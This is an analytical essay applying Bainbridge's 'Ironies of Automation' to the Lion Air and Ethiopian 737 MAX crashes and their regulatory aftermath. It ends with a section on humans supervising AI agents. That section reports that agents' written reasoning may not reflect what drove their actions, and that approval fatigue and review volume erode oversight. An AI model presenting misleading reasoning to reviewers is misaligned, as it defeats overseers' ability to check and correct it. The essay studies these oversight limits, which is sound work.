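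The standard experiment is in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and looked at what happened when the system failed. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from processing information actively to receiving it passively.

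*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task. The researchers divided the work between person and computer in various ways and made the automation fail. People recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions. This is close to Bainbridge's view that operators get part of their picture of the system from doing the work.

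The experiments support her premise, but their conditions differ from a cockpit emergency. They found slower decisions rather than failed recoveries, and participants did not have to pull on a heavy control column while deciding. Because a laboratory session is too short for much skill to fade, people can evidently lose awareness without first losing skill. This is a reason to classify the lack of awareness under the leftover-task thesis rather than the disuse thesis.

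The experiments imply that people who carry out the actions themselves should cope better with a failure than people who watch. Both captains were flying by hand when MCAS activated, so on this evidence they should, if anything, have had an advantage.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance studies for the half-hour limit and concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. This leaves open who will notice when the alarm stops working. To keep operators attentive, some plants required them to log readings, but Bainbridge doubts this works because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

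Endsley makes a weaker claim in her testimony to Congress. She says that people are generally poor at passive monitoring, that their attention can decline significantly, and that too much trust in the automation makes this worse. Her claim is easier to defend than Bainbridge's "humanly impossible", because someone whose attention has declined will miss more signals but not all of them. The difference may matter little to a designer, since one missed signal can cause an accident.

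Which version is right hardly matters for these two crashes. Both flights lasted only minutes, and the stick shaker started at or just after lift-off, so the crews had no quiet half hour in which their attention could fade and didn't need to be vigilant to notice that something was wrong.

### Pilots who were already in control

MCAS ran only with the autopilot off, so it could not surprise a crew that was monitoring the autopilot. The captains were already moving the controls and seeing the results, which is how Bainbridge thought an operator builds a mental picture of the system. The Lion Air captain's picture was good enough for him to keep the aircraft in trim through more than 20 nose-down commands from MCAS.

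Two moments come closer to what Bainbridge described. One was on Ethiopian 302, when the autopilot disengaged four seconds before MCAS activated, which looks like a sudden handover from machine to pilot. But it seems unlikely that the captain had lost touch with the aircraft, because the autopilot had been on for only 32 seconds and he had been flying by hand until then.

Bainbridge's point about taking over a process applies better to the last minute of Lion Air 610, when the captain gave control to the first officer. Her plant operators come in early to get a feel for the process, but the first officer accepted control six seconds after the captain asked him to. He had been in the cockpit throughout, but had spent much of the flight searching for a checklist, reading it and answering the radio. His instruments showed the altitude and the position of the stabilizer, but they couldn't show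 him that the captain had been answering each automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer with a long correction, and the captain didn't tell him.

The premise about working storage does seem to explain one part of the first crash, the handover between the two pilots. But the first officer had not been at the controls because of the usual division of work between pilots, and he would have been in the same position on an aircraft with no autopilot.

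Endsley attributes low situation awareness around automation to poor displays, failing vigilance, and the lower engagement of people who monitor a system instead of operating it. The last two causes apply to people who are passively monitoring, so low awareness among pilots who were flying by hand would have to come mainly from the displays and alerts.

### One fault, several alarms

The false angle-of-attack reading appeared to the crews as several separate problems. The NTSB lists the stick shaker, airspeed and altitude readings that were lower on the captain's side, and, on the Ethiopian flight, a master caution, which is a general light that prompts pilots to look for a more specific warning.

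Some of this evidence was misleading because it was consistent with an aircraft flying too slowly. The captain's side of the cockpit showed both a low airspeed and a stall warning. Even the nose-down trim would fit, since lowering the nose is the remedy for a stall. The pilots could see the contradiction only when they compared the captain's instruments with the first officer's.

The alerts also required different responses, lowering the nose for a stall warning and following the unreliable airspeed procedure for disagreeing airspeeds. Only the turning trim wheel and the increasing force needed to hold the control column pointed to the stabilizer, and the pilots were already busy with the other alerts when these signs appeared.

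The NTSB explains that this is a general problem with closely connected systems, because each system that receives bad data can produce its own alert. Citing earlier research, it says competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. An FAA team had warned in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to identify the primary failure. Federal rules already required that crews be able to understand alerts even when several come at once, but Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had left out the other alerts.

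Alerts take up time as well as attention. Endsley points out that the Lion Air pilots spent time trying to run the checklists for the alerts and checking their readings with air traffic control. She also argues that pilots don't always respond promptly even to a single alarm. She cites Boeing's data on 17 years of accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. In 26 per cent of them, the pilots responded slowly, wrongly or not at all to the ground-proximity alarm. The data leave out flights on which pilots heard the alarm and climbed to safety, so they don't show how often pilots fail to respond, but they do show that an alarm with one clear meaning is sometimes not enough.

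The alerts' contribution differed between the flights. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before had the same stick shaker and disagreement warnings, yet they noticed after several activations that the aircraft was trimming itself. The Ethiopian pilots had most likely moved the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first activation, though investigators dispute whether the disagreement warnings appeared in their cockpit. Simultaneous alerts are therefore a good explanation of why the crew of Lion Air 610 never settled on the trim as their main problem, but they explain much less about Ethiopian 302, except perhaps why nobody dealt with the speed.

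### What the cockpit did not show

The cockpit didn't indicate the cause of the problem, though it gave too many indications of the consequences. Endsley told Congress that no display showed when MCAS was moving the trim or helped the pilots see that it was acting on false data. In her view, pilots need more information once automation is doing part of the job, not less, as she says some engineers assume, because they have to follow the state of both the aircraft and the automation and need a way to check whether the automation is working properly.

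Boeing offered a display of the angle of attack as an optional extra. It classed both this display and the light that warns when the angle-of-attack vanes disagree as supplementary information that pilots didn't need to operate the aircraft. Endsley argues that Boeing should have reconsidered this classification when it added MCAS, which relied on the vanes. Airlines could hardly judge whether the display was worth buying without knowing about MCAS.

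KNKT found that the Lion Air aircraft did not display the message that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack vanes disagree. A working message would have identified the common source of the alerts, which no other indication did. But a pilot who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to connect a faulty vane with the trim, so the message alone might not have led the Lion Air crew to the cutout switches. It would have been more useful to the Ethiopian Airlines crew, because the FAA's emergency directive of November 2018 had by then connected a false angle-of-attack reading with repeated nose-down trim. That crew found the switches quickly anyway, so the message could have saved them a few seconds at most.

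An indicator for MCAS itself would probably have helped the first crew more, because the turning trim wheel doesn't show which system is moving it.

### Camouflage and obvious failure

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for its effects. If ice slowly builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot will keep the aircraft level by moving the controls a little further each minute. The pilots may see nothing unusual until the autopilot can move the controls no further, and by then the problem may be too large for them to handle.

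MCAS created the disturbance instead of cancelling it. On Lion Air 610, the captain cancelled it by trimming back after each push, so the aircraft was in trim and felt normal when he handed it over. Bainbridge describes automation camouflaging a failure in this way, and good hand-flying can evidently do the same.

Her second claim is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Engineers often count graceful degradation, in which performance worsens gradually, as an advantage of people over machines. She thought designers should not copy it in computers, because a gradual failure is hard to spot.

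The failures on the MAX were obvious in the sense that both crews knew almost at once that something had failed. The angle-of-attack vane on the Ethiopian aircraft failed abruptly, and the captain's control column shook for most of the flight. But this wasn't enough for the crews to identify what had failed. Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously is useful here only if "obviously" means that the operator can identify the failed part. She came close to saying this when she wrote that many flashing red lights would confuse an operator more than help him.

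MCAS responded correctly to a false reading, so it had no malfunction to signal. An automatic system can warn of a false input only if it can detect one, for example by comparing two sensors. According to Endsley, Boeing had built such a comparison into another version of MCAS, for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

Endsley recommends "graceful degradation", which Bainbridge warned against, but they differ mostly in what they mean by the term. Endsley means that automation that stops getting good data should check itself and send the pilot a message. Bainbridge objected to gradual failures that gave the operator no warning, so she would presumably have accepted reduced service with a clear warning.

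### The unwatched speed on Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian captain was controlling the pitch by hand, but the automatic throttle was still on and responsible for the thrust. A pilot can be out of the loop on one part of a task while fully occupied with another, and the classic account is most likely to apply in that situation.

With the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft accelerated past the 238 knots the crew had selected to about 340, its maximum operating speed. Endsley allows that the pilots may not have understood how speed was adding to their control problems. But she thinks it more likely that they lost awareness of the speed because they relied too much on the automatic throttle, which Boeing's manual recommends for every phase of flight. On her reading, they did not notice when the throttle stopped managing their speed. The 777 crew at San Francisco made a similar mistake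 when their speed fell.

However, her account dates from 2019, when only the preliminary report on the accident was available. The captain's airspeed display was also reading low, and his column was shaking to warn of a stall. A pilot who thought these indications might be right would have been reluctant to reduce thrust, whatever he thought of the automatic throttle.

The overspeed warning also fits poorly with Endsley's explanation. Relying on a machine can explain why pilots miss a quiet change, but it doesn't explain well why they would leave a continuous warning unanswered for more than two minutes. Overload explains that better, since the pilots were pulling hard on the column while a stall warning and an overspeed warning were both active. Endsley herself says that a heavy workload makes people fixate on one task, and notes that the captain had only a very inexperienced first officer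 to help him.

An aside in Bainbridge's paper fits at least as well. She writes that operators who control a process by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of that task, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in the others. The captain's task was to hold the nose up, and speed was not part of it. If that is the explanation, automation need not have contributed to the crew losing track of the speed.

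Both explanations may be partly right. Reliance could account for the first minute, before the warning, and overload for the rest. A simulator study could distinguish between them by giving crews the same failure and the same forces, with the automatic throttle on for half and off for the rest. If only the crews with the throttle on let the speed climb too high, Endsley's reading would look much stronger.

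### The contrast with Air France 447

Air France flight 447 is a better example of the classic account. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had flown for more than three and a half hours, nearly all of it on autopilot, when ice blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude and at night. One of them raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

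| Premise | Air France 447 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, quiet watch comes first | Yes, several hours | No, alarm at take-off | No, alarm just after lift-off |
| Automation hands control to a person | Yes, without warning | No, captain already flying by hand | Barely, after 32 seconds on autopilot |
| The person taking over lacks a current picture | Probably | Probably true of the first officer, who took over from the captain | Doubtful, except for speed |
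| Alerts fail to lead the crew to the cause | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the crew soon suspected the trim |

The flights differ clearly in the first two rows but are similar in the last. The NTSB cites Air France 447 because it resembles the MAX accidents. BEA had concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked probes from the series of failure messages on the Airbus's display, or connect the messages with the right procedure. It recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such cases. By February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash, that recommendation had been closed with a response rated "partially adequate".

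Air France 447 is difficult to use as evidence for Bainbridge's argument because its pilots had both a long period of passive monitoring and confusing messages. We can't tell from the accident how much the monitoring contributed. The crew of Lion Air 610 had no such period and also failed to find the cause, which suggests that confusing alerts may be enough to keep a crew from diagnosing a problem.

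The Air France pilots, though, had an easier aircraft to fly. After the autopilot disconnected, nothing kept pushing the nose down, and holding a normal attitude and thrust would have kept them safe until the probes cleared. They lost control anyway, which is some reason to think that the hours of monitoring, or the shock of the handover, harmed their performance.

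## Remedies proposed in 1983 and changes made to the 737 MAX

Much of Bainbridge's 1983 paper is about remedies. Some would help the operator act as a fallback, while others would make the fallback less necessary. The first response to the Lion Air crash was meant only to help pilots act as a fallback. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised runaway stabilizer procedure as an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later with the original software still installed.

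### What Bainbridge proposed

To help operators notice rare failures, Bainbridge wanted alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and some analysis of them to direct the operator to the right part of the plant. Displays could also show the values the process should have. She doubted that such displays would help much, because operators won't watch a screen if the control system almost never fails, and a computer that can calculate the right values can do the monitoring itself. She also rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it.

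An operator who has only been watching a process lacks an up-to-date understanding of its state. Bainbridge thought the process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and inexpensive, so that nobody has to take over.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skills. If managers found that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice. A primitive simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

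Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of a set response to each fault. For example, a trainer could give operators a rare failure they don't know about and have them work it out from what they already know.

### A system that switches itself off

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set out what had to change before the MAX could fly again. The FAA required pilot training separately.

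| Change | What it does | Effect on the human fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both AOA sensors | Turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Less necessary |
| One activation per event | Prevents another push until the AOA has returned to a low value | Less necessary |
| Limited authority | Stops the trim while the pilots can still control pitch with the column alone | Less urgent, though a pilot must still pull |
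| Cross-check between the flight control computers | Detects and stops false trim commands | Less necessary |
| Working AOA disagree alert | Appears when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds | Supports it |
| Eight new or revised checklists | Tell crews how to respond to trim faults and false readings | Support it |
| Simulator training | Gives pilots practice with these failures | Supports it |

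The software changes matter most. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) said that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure should not depend on how promptly the crew follows a procedure. The original hazard rating had depended on a prompt crew response. The FAA's aim is closer than that rating to Boeing's own instructions for safe design.

The new software would almost certainly have prevented both crashes, because it disables MCAS when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On both flights they differed by far more than that for over a minute before the flaps were fully up, so the software would have disabled MCAS before it could act.

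This is a smaller version of the automatic shutdown Bainbridge discussed. Nobody can simply stop an aircraft in flight, but MCAS is only one of its functions, and stopping it does little harm. MCAS changes how heavy the column feels at angles of attack that normal flights don't reach, and the FAA found that the MAX can continue flying and land safely without it.

The FAA accepted two sensors partly because shutting down MCAS does little harm. The British Airline Pilots Association and families of people killed on Ethiopian 302 wanted at least three AOA values, so that if one disagreed with the others, the system could identify and discard it, which is impossible with only two. The FAA replied that this would be necessary only if MCAS had to keep working after a sensor failed. That reasoning is sound for MCAS, but false AOA data also affects the stick shaker and the airspeed display, and pilots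 still have to work out which side's instruments are correct.

The protection has one gap, because if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS can continue for the rest of that flight using only the other. A second failure, such as a bird breaking the remaining vane, could then trigger MCAS falsely. The FAA considered this combination extremely improbable but had its engineers and pilots test it. They found that MCAS would push the nose down only once and that the pilots could control the aircraft with the column, the trim switches or both.

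The review also found a problem unrelated to AOA sensors. In an extremely remote case, a fault inside a flight control computer could have moved the stabilizer in a way that required timely action by the pilots. The original design had therefore relied on pilots responding promptly in at least one other situation. Boeing added the cross-check between the computers to address this fault.

### What the redesign leaves to the pilots

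A pilot with a faulty AOA vane may still have a shaking column and airspeeds and altitudes that disagree. The pilot may now also get an AOA disagree message, a master caution and a light showing that the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, has failed. The Lion Air crew never had the AOA disagree message, which identifies the source of the trouble. But there are now more alerts, and the directive did not add the alarm analysis Bainbridge asked for, which would rank them.

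Several groups, including Ethiopian Airlines, asked for an indication that MCAS was moving the stabilizer. The FAA refused because pilots can already see and hear the trim wheels turn, a cue they know from the older speed trim system, and because another signal could distract them when the aircraft really is close to a stall. The first reason looks weak after the crashes, since van Paassen and colleagues argued that familiarity had taught pilots to ignore the wheels. The second is better, particularly now that a false activation is much less likely.

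The control column also still has the inconsistency that Barshi and colleagues found, because pulling back doesn't stop nose-down trim while MCAS is active.

The FAA required new tests of the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Boeing used a mock-up to measure how much force pilots could apply, and showed that the system complied with the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian crew exceeded that speed, so the result offers little reassurance that a crew in the same position could turn the wheel. The changes to MCAS offer better protection, because it should no longer move the stabilizer so far out of trim.

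### Retraining and the final irony

An earlier FAA draft of the MAX training requirements, based on a March 2019 evaluation, required classroom instruction on MCAS but no simulator session, according to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*. By October 2020 the FAA had proposed five simulator scenarios, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (2020). AIN (2020) reported that each pilot would also see MCAS activate during an approach to a stall or a full stall.

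The FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a notice to its inspectors, required American airline pilots to complete the new training before flying the modified aircraft. Inspectors only had to recommend the training to private operators. Simulators also had to reproduce the forces on the trim wheel well enough for training.

Later training covers much of what went wrong on the two flights. The FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022) requires pilots to practise these things, among others:

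- relieving the force on the column with the electric trim before they use the cutout switches;
- trimming by hand, including how airspeed affects the force they need;
- flying with unreliable airspeed caused by a false high AOA reading;
- working out what has happened, and what to do first, when one fault sets off several alerts.

The last item comes closest to the general strategies Bainbridge wanted, because pilots could use the same approach with a fault nobody has foreseen. The others mainly address failures that have already happened. But it is uncertain how well even the last item will carry over to new faults. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

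Pilots must repeat the trim, runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed exercises at least once every 36 months. Bainbridge called for "frequent practice" of any response that has to be quick, and three years is a long gap. In the 1971 experiment on pilots who stopped flying, memory for procedures had faded within four months. Working pilots stay in better practice overall, but they are unlikely to practise responding to a runaway stabilizer between simulator sessions.

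This problem underlies Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms give operators free practice, and a company that eliminates the alarms has to pay for a substitute. That investment is hard to justify financially because it prepares operators for events they may never face.

"Ironies of Automation" suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Pilots of the redesigned MAX do get more training on a system that is less likely to fail, but the FAA increased the training because two crashes had shown that the old training was inadequate, not because the new software was more reliable. It also required extra training for pilots of the previous 737, which never had MCAS, because that plane's warnings, air data and trim systems are similar to the MAX's.

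Bainbridge's irony also depends on the system needing a person when it fails. The new MCAS mostly doesn't need one, because it switches itself off and the aircraft flies on without it. If engineers can make a failure harmless, there is less reason to train pilots to handle it.

The irony applies better to the rest of the problem. The software can't identify which airspeed reading is correct, and false AOA readings are so rare that many pilots will never encounter one in service. The simulator may be the only place those pilots can practice.

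The MAX before the crashes is perhaps an even better example of Bainbridge's warning. Boeing did not expect crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation and left it out of their training. By her reasoning, rare encounters with MCAS were a reason to train pilots on it, as long as their response to a failure mattered.

### Rules for the next aircraft

Redesigning one aircraft does not correct the assumptions that made the first design acceptable. The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16, most of them about aircraft in general:

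- **A-19-10 and A-19-11.** Recheck any safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct action by pilots, taking account of every alert they might face. The first covers the MAX and the second covers all other airliners with American certificates.
- **A-19-12.** Tell foreign regulators about the second of these and encourage them to consider it.
- **A-19-13 and A-19-14.** Develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write them into the rules and re-examine the assumptions in existing guidance.
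- **A-19-15 and A-19-16.** Set design standards for systems that show crews more clearly what has failed and what matters most, then require such systems on airliners.

By November 2020 the NTSB had noted "positive progress" on the safety assessments for the MAX, in comments that the FAA quoted in its directive. This was probably the easiest part of the work, because the new software makes the pilots' speed of response much less important. The FAA could therefore approve the MAX without determining how quickly pilots respond, but it will still need to determine this for any aircraft whose safety depends on it.

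In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Starting two years later, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to do first. This requirement is close to Bainbridge's analysis of alarms and to the NTSB's last two recommendations. But it threatened the certification of the shorter MAX 7 and the longer MAX 10, which have the older style of alerting and had not yet been certified.

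In December 2022, within days of the deadline, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the crew-alerting requirement. In return, it required two additions to the MAX family. The first is an extra angle-of-attack value calculated from other data, much like the third source that the FAA had judged unnecessary for MCAS two years earlier. The second is a way for pilots to silence false overspeed and stall warnings, including the stick shaker that distracted the crews in both crashes. Both additions make it easier for pilots to take over when automation fails, but neither sorts the alerts for them.

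The case for the exemption was reasonable, since two different alerting systems might confuse pilots who move between versions of the 737. But the timetable for fitting the additions to existing aircraft starts when the FAA certifies the MAX 10, so any delay in certification also delays those improvements. The FAA had certified neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, although it has drafted a revision of its training report that adds the MAX 7.

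The FAA also revised its general rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. The revision made the criteria more consistent across aircraft systems, including flight controls, and focused on hidden failures that can combine with later ones. This should make dangerous combinations of faults harder to overlook. It does less to address the NTSB's main concern, because an assessment that covers every combination of faults can still assume too much of the pilots.

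### Do the remedies treat people as the fault?

Hollnagel and Dekker would object to much of this. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation all have ironies, because engineers use them to control the variability of human performance. In their view, that variability keeps systems working when the plans for them turn out to be wrong.

Some training has been compared to the bed of Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. Training can cut people down by teaching them to do only what the system requires, or stretch them by giving them abilities they would not otherwise have.

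Hollnagel and Dekker criticise procedures and design because work as planners imagine it differs from work as people do it. Planners write a procedure for a situation they imagine, so departing from it can be safer in an unusual situation. New equipment can also create work its designers did not expect. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study of anaesthetists who had to complete an elaborate set-up before each operation to make a new monitoring system show what they needed. Designers end up relying on an imagined worker who usually follows the rules and becomes creative when the rules fail.

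The MAX case supports part of this. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully reverse each nose-down movement of the stabilizer and would recognise a runaway stabilizer from an unfamiliar pattern. The crew who flew the aircraft on the evening before the first crash survived partly by improvising, with help from a third pilot whose presence no procedure required.

Hollnagel and Dekker go too far when they say that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined the work that needed doing, because the crew of the previous Lion Air flight did work it out. Variability in how pilots responded also did harm on the two flights that crashed. The Lion Air captain and first officer trimmed very differently against the same fault, and the first officer's way of trimming led to the crash. The Ethiopian crew departed from the checklist when they turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.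 Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability should stay "within acceptable limits", but whoever sets those limits has to imagine how the work should go.

A defender of the remedies can also point out that the most important changes to the MAX don't try to make pilots more uniform. Comparing two sensors requires nothing of pilots, and limiting MCAS lets them survive with a wider range of responses. Training in general strategies is the kind that extends pilots' abilities. Hollnagel and Dekker seem to want more such training, since they complain that Boeing denied pilots the chance to prepare for MCAS.

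The criticism applies more strongly to the checklists and to the evaluations the FAA used to approve the changes. Using airline pilots meant to represent those who would fly the MAX was an improvement, but the pilots were in a simulator and knew they were taking part in an evaluation. The NTSB called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, which would narrow the gap between imagined and actual work but not close it.

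Hollnagel and Dekker themselves suggest asking people about their work before the design is finished, with questions such as what is the stupidest thing the system makes them do. This would not replace a sensor comparison, but it takes little time or money. In its hazard rating, Boeing assumed that the trim wheel turning by itself would alert pilots. If Boeing had asked 737 pilots how they reacted to this movement, some might have said that it happened all the time and they took no notice.

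## Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

Boeing could repair MCAS by comparing two sensors because engineers knew exactly what MCAS should do and when. Other automatic systems are harder to check because companies install them to make decisions faster or better than people can, then ask an operator to confirm that the system is deciding well. Bainbridge considered this a more serious irony than poor vigilance.

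### The impossible monitoring task

To check a process, an operator has to know what it should be doing. Bainbridge points out that this is already difficult in a batch process, where the correct values change as the batch proceeds, so the operator needs special training or a special display.

When a machine works too fast for the operator to repeat its calculation in time, he can only judge whether the result looks "acceptable". But if the company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the decision, he has no sound standard for what is acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

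Suppose software on a power network shifts load away from a line that looks healthy, and the operator disagrees. The software may have made a mistake, or it may have accounted for something he missed. If he overrides it whenever he disagrees, he loses the better decisions the company bought it for, but if he never overrides it, he isn't monitoring it.

Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions himself and checking the computer added to his work.

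Bainbridge's "impossible" is too strong for some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't find the way out of a maze can still follow a marked route and see whether it leads out. People can also recognise many bad outcomes without understanding the decisions behind them. Bainbridge's claim is most convincing when good and bad decisions look alike until it is too late to act.

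The 737 MAX crashes hardly test the premise that the system makes better decisions than its supervisor. MCAS followed a simple rule, and Boeing's reason for installing it was not that it could judge an approaching stall better than a pilot. A pilot who knew the rule and the true angle of attack could have told at once that the nose-down trim was wrong. The Lion Air crew didn't know the rule, and both crews had misleading instruments and little time, but MCAS was no better at making decisions than they were.

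### Degree of automation and recovery from failure

Endsley described a related problem to Congress, which she called the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She expects this to get worse as automation becomes more capable. She thinks better design and more vigilant people can only partly solve the problem, because people are less engaged when they watch a task than when they do it.

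The conundrum concerns people who lose track of what is happening, as does most of the experimental evidence. But even an operator who paid constant attention would fail at Bainbridge's impossible task.

Researchers study this by varying the degree of automation, meaning how many steps the machine does, from gathering information to acting, and how much of each step. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 such studies. Several of the researchers behind it later defended it in a reply to critics (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). They call the pattern they found the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

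The researchers ranked each study's conditions from least to most automated and calculated how well this order matched the order of people's results. A score of 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. While the automation worked, performance rose with more automation (average score 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

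The trade-off looked much steeper when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Six studies compared these two kinds of system, and their score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so this figure is very uncertain. The scores also reflect only how consistently performance rose or fell, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many more failures people would miss.

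Critics doubt that the pattern applies to experts at work. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only 4 of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. Most of the scores from those four were zero. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, with varying amounts of software help. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The crews handled failures no worse with more automation, and their workload didn't change.

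In an earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) described a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. They searched the records and found 17 probable cases of operators losing touch with the plant. After experts had examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. But their slides also show that, in the experiment with the licensed crews, the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern.

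Wickens and colleagues replied that the licensed crews had never faced the right kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software guiding the crews kept working and might be expected to help them manage such a fault. They argued that a proper test would have made the software itself stop or recommend a wrong step. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal an effect. They consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex workplaces.

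The objection about the valve is the strongest, because a supervisor's main worry is that the automation itself will go wrong. Even so, the meta-analysis remains weak because it has very little evidence from experts. It also covers only complete breakdowns, in which the automation stopped and people had to take over. The human monitor Bainbridge describes has a harder job, because he must notice that a machine is making bad decisions while it is still running.

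### Why accidents can fall anyway

Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it. This is an objection to the conundrum, because if automation makes people worse at catching failures, one might expect accidents to rise.

They need not, because the number of failures that get through depends on two things:

uncaught failures = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures below are invented to show how the two interact.

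| System | Failure rate | Failures people catch | Uncaught failures per 100,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 7 |
| Twice as reliable | 1 in 2,000 | 30% | 35 |

In the second row, people have become far worse at catching failures, but fewer failures get through than before. The third row has the same decline, but reliability has only doubled, so more than three times as many failures get through as with the original system.

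The share of failures that people miss has risen from 10 to 70 per cent, so the system must become at least seven times as reliable to make up for it. The harm that poor monitoring can do is also limited, because even if people caught nothing, a system ten times as reliable as the original would let through 10 failures per 100,000 operations, the same as before.

Aviation's record is therefore compatible with Endsley's conundrum if reliability improved enough. The accident rate can't confirm the conundrum, though, because it combines both factors and also reflects better training and oversight. A company that tracks only how often its automation fails likewise can't tell whether its system resembles the second row or the third.

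The example assumes that every failure does equal harm and that the amount of work stays the same, but cheap automation often increases it. If the system in the second row performed ten times as many operations, 70 failures would get through for every 10 that got through before.

### AI agents and their reviewers

That last point matters for AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise agents.

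A person using an agent must both get the work done and oversee the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them. Repeated requests for permission to continue can also cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

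Bainbridge wanted computers to decide in ways that people could follow. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the agents' actions. It can also be too long and scattered to review.

Their paper is a position paper based on other people's research, so it can't establish how often supervisors of agents miss serious errors. They also argue that using AI erodes the skills supervision requires, but the volume of work could overwhelm even a reviewer with intact skills.

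Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they can provide figures on this. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

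The company came close to its target in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the added ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more pull requests than people were, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

The quality figures are more reassuring. Developers reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, and fixes after merging didn't become more common. The software may have been catching what people no longer caught, or people may never have caught much. Reversals and quick fixes may also be a poor measure of the damage, since they only reflect problems that somebody has noticed, and a security flaw could go unnoticed for years. A steady rate also means more reversals in total when there are more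 changes.

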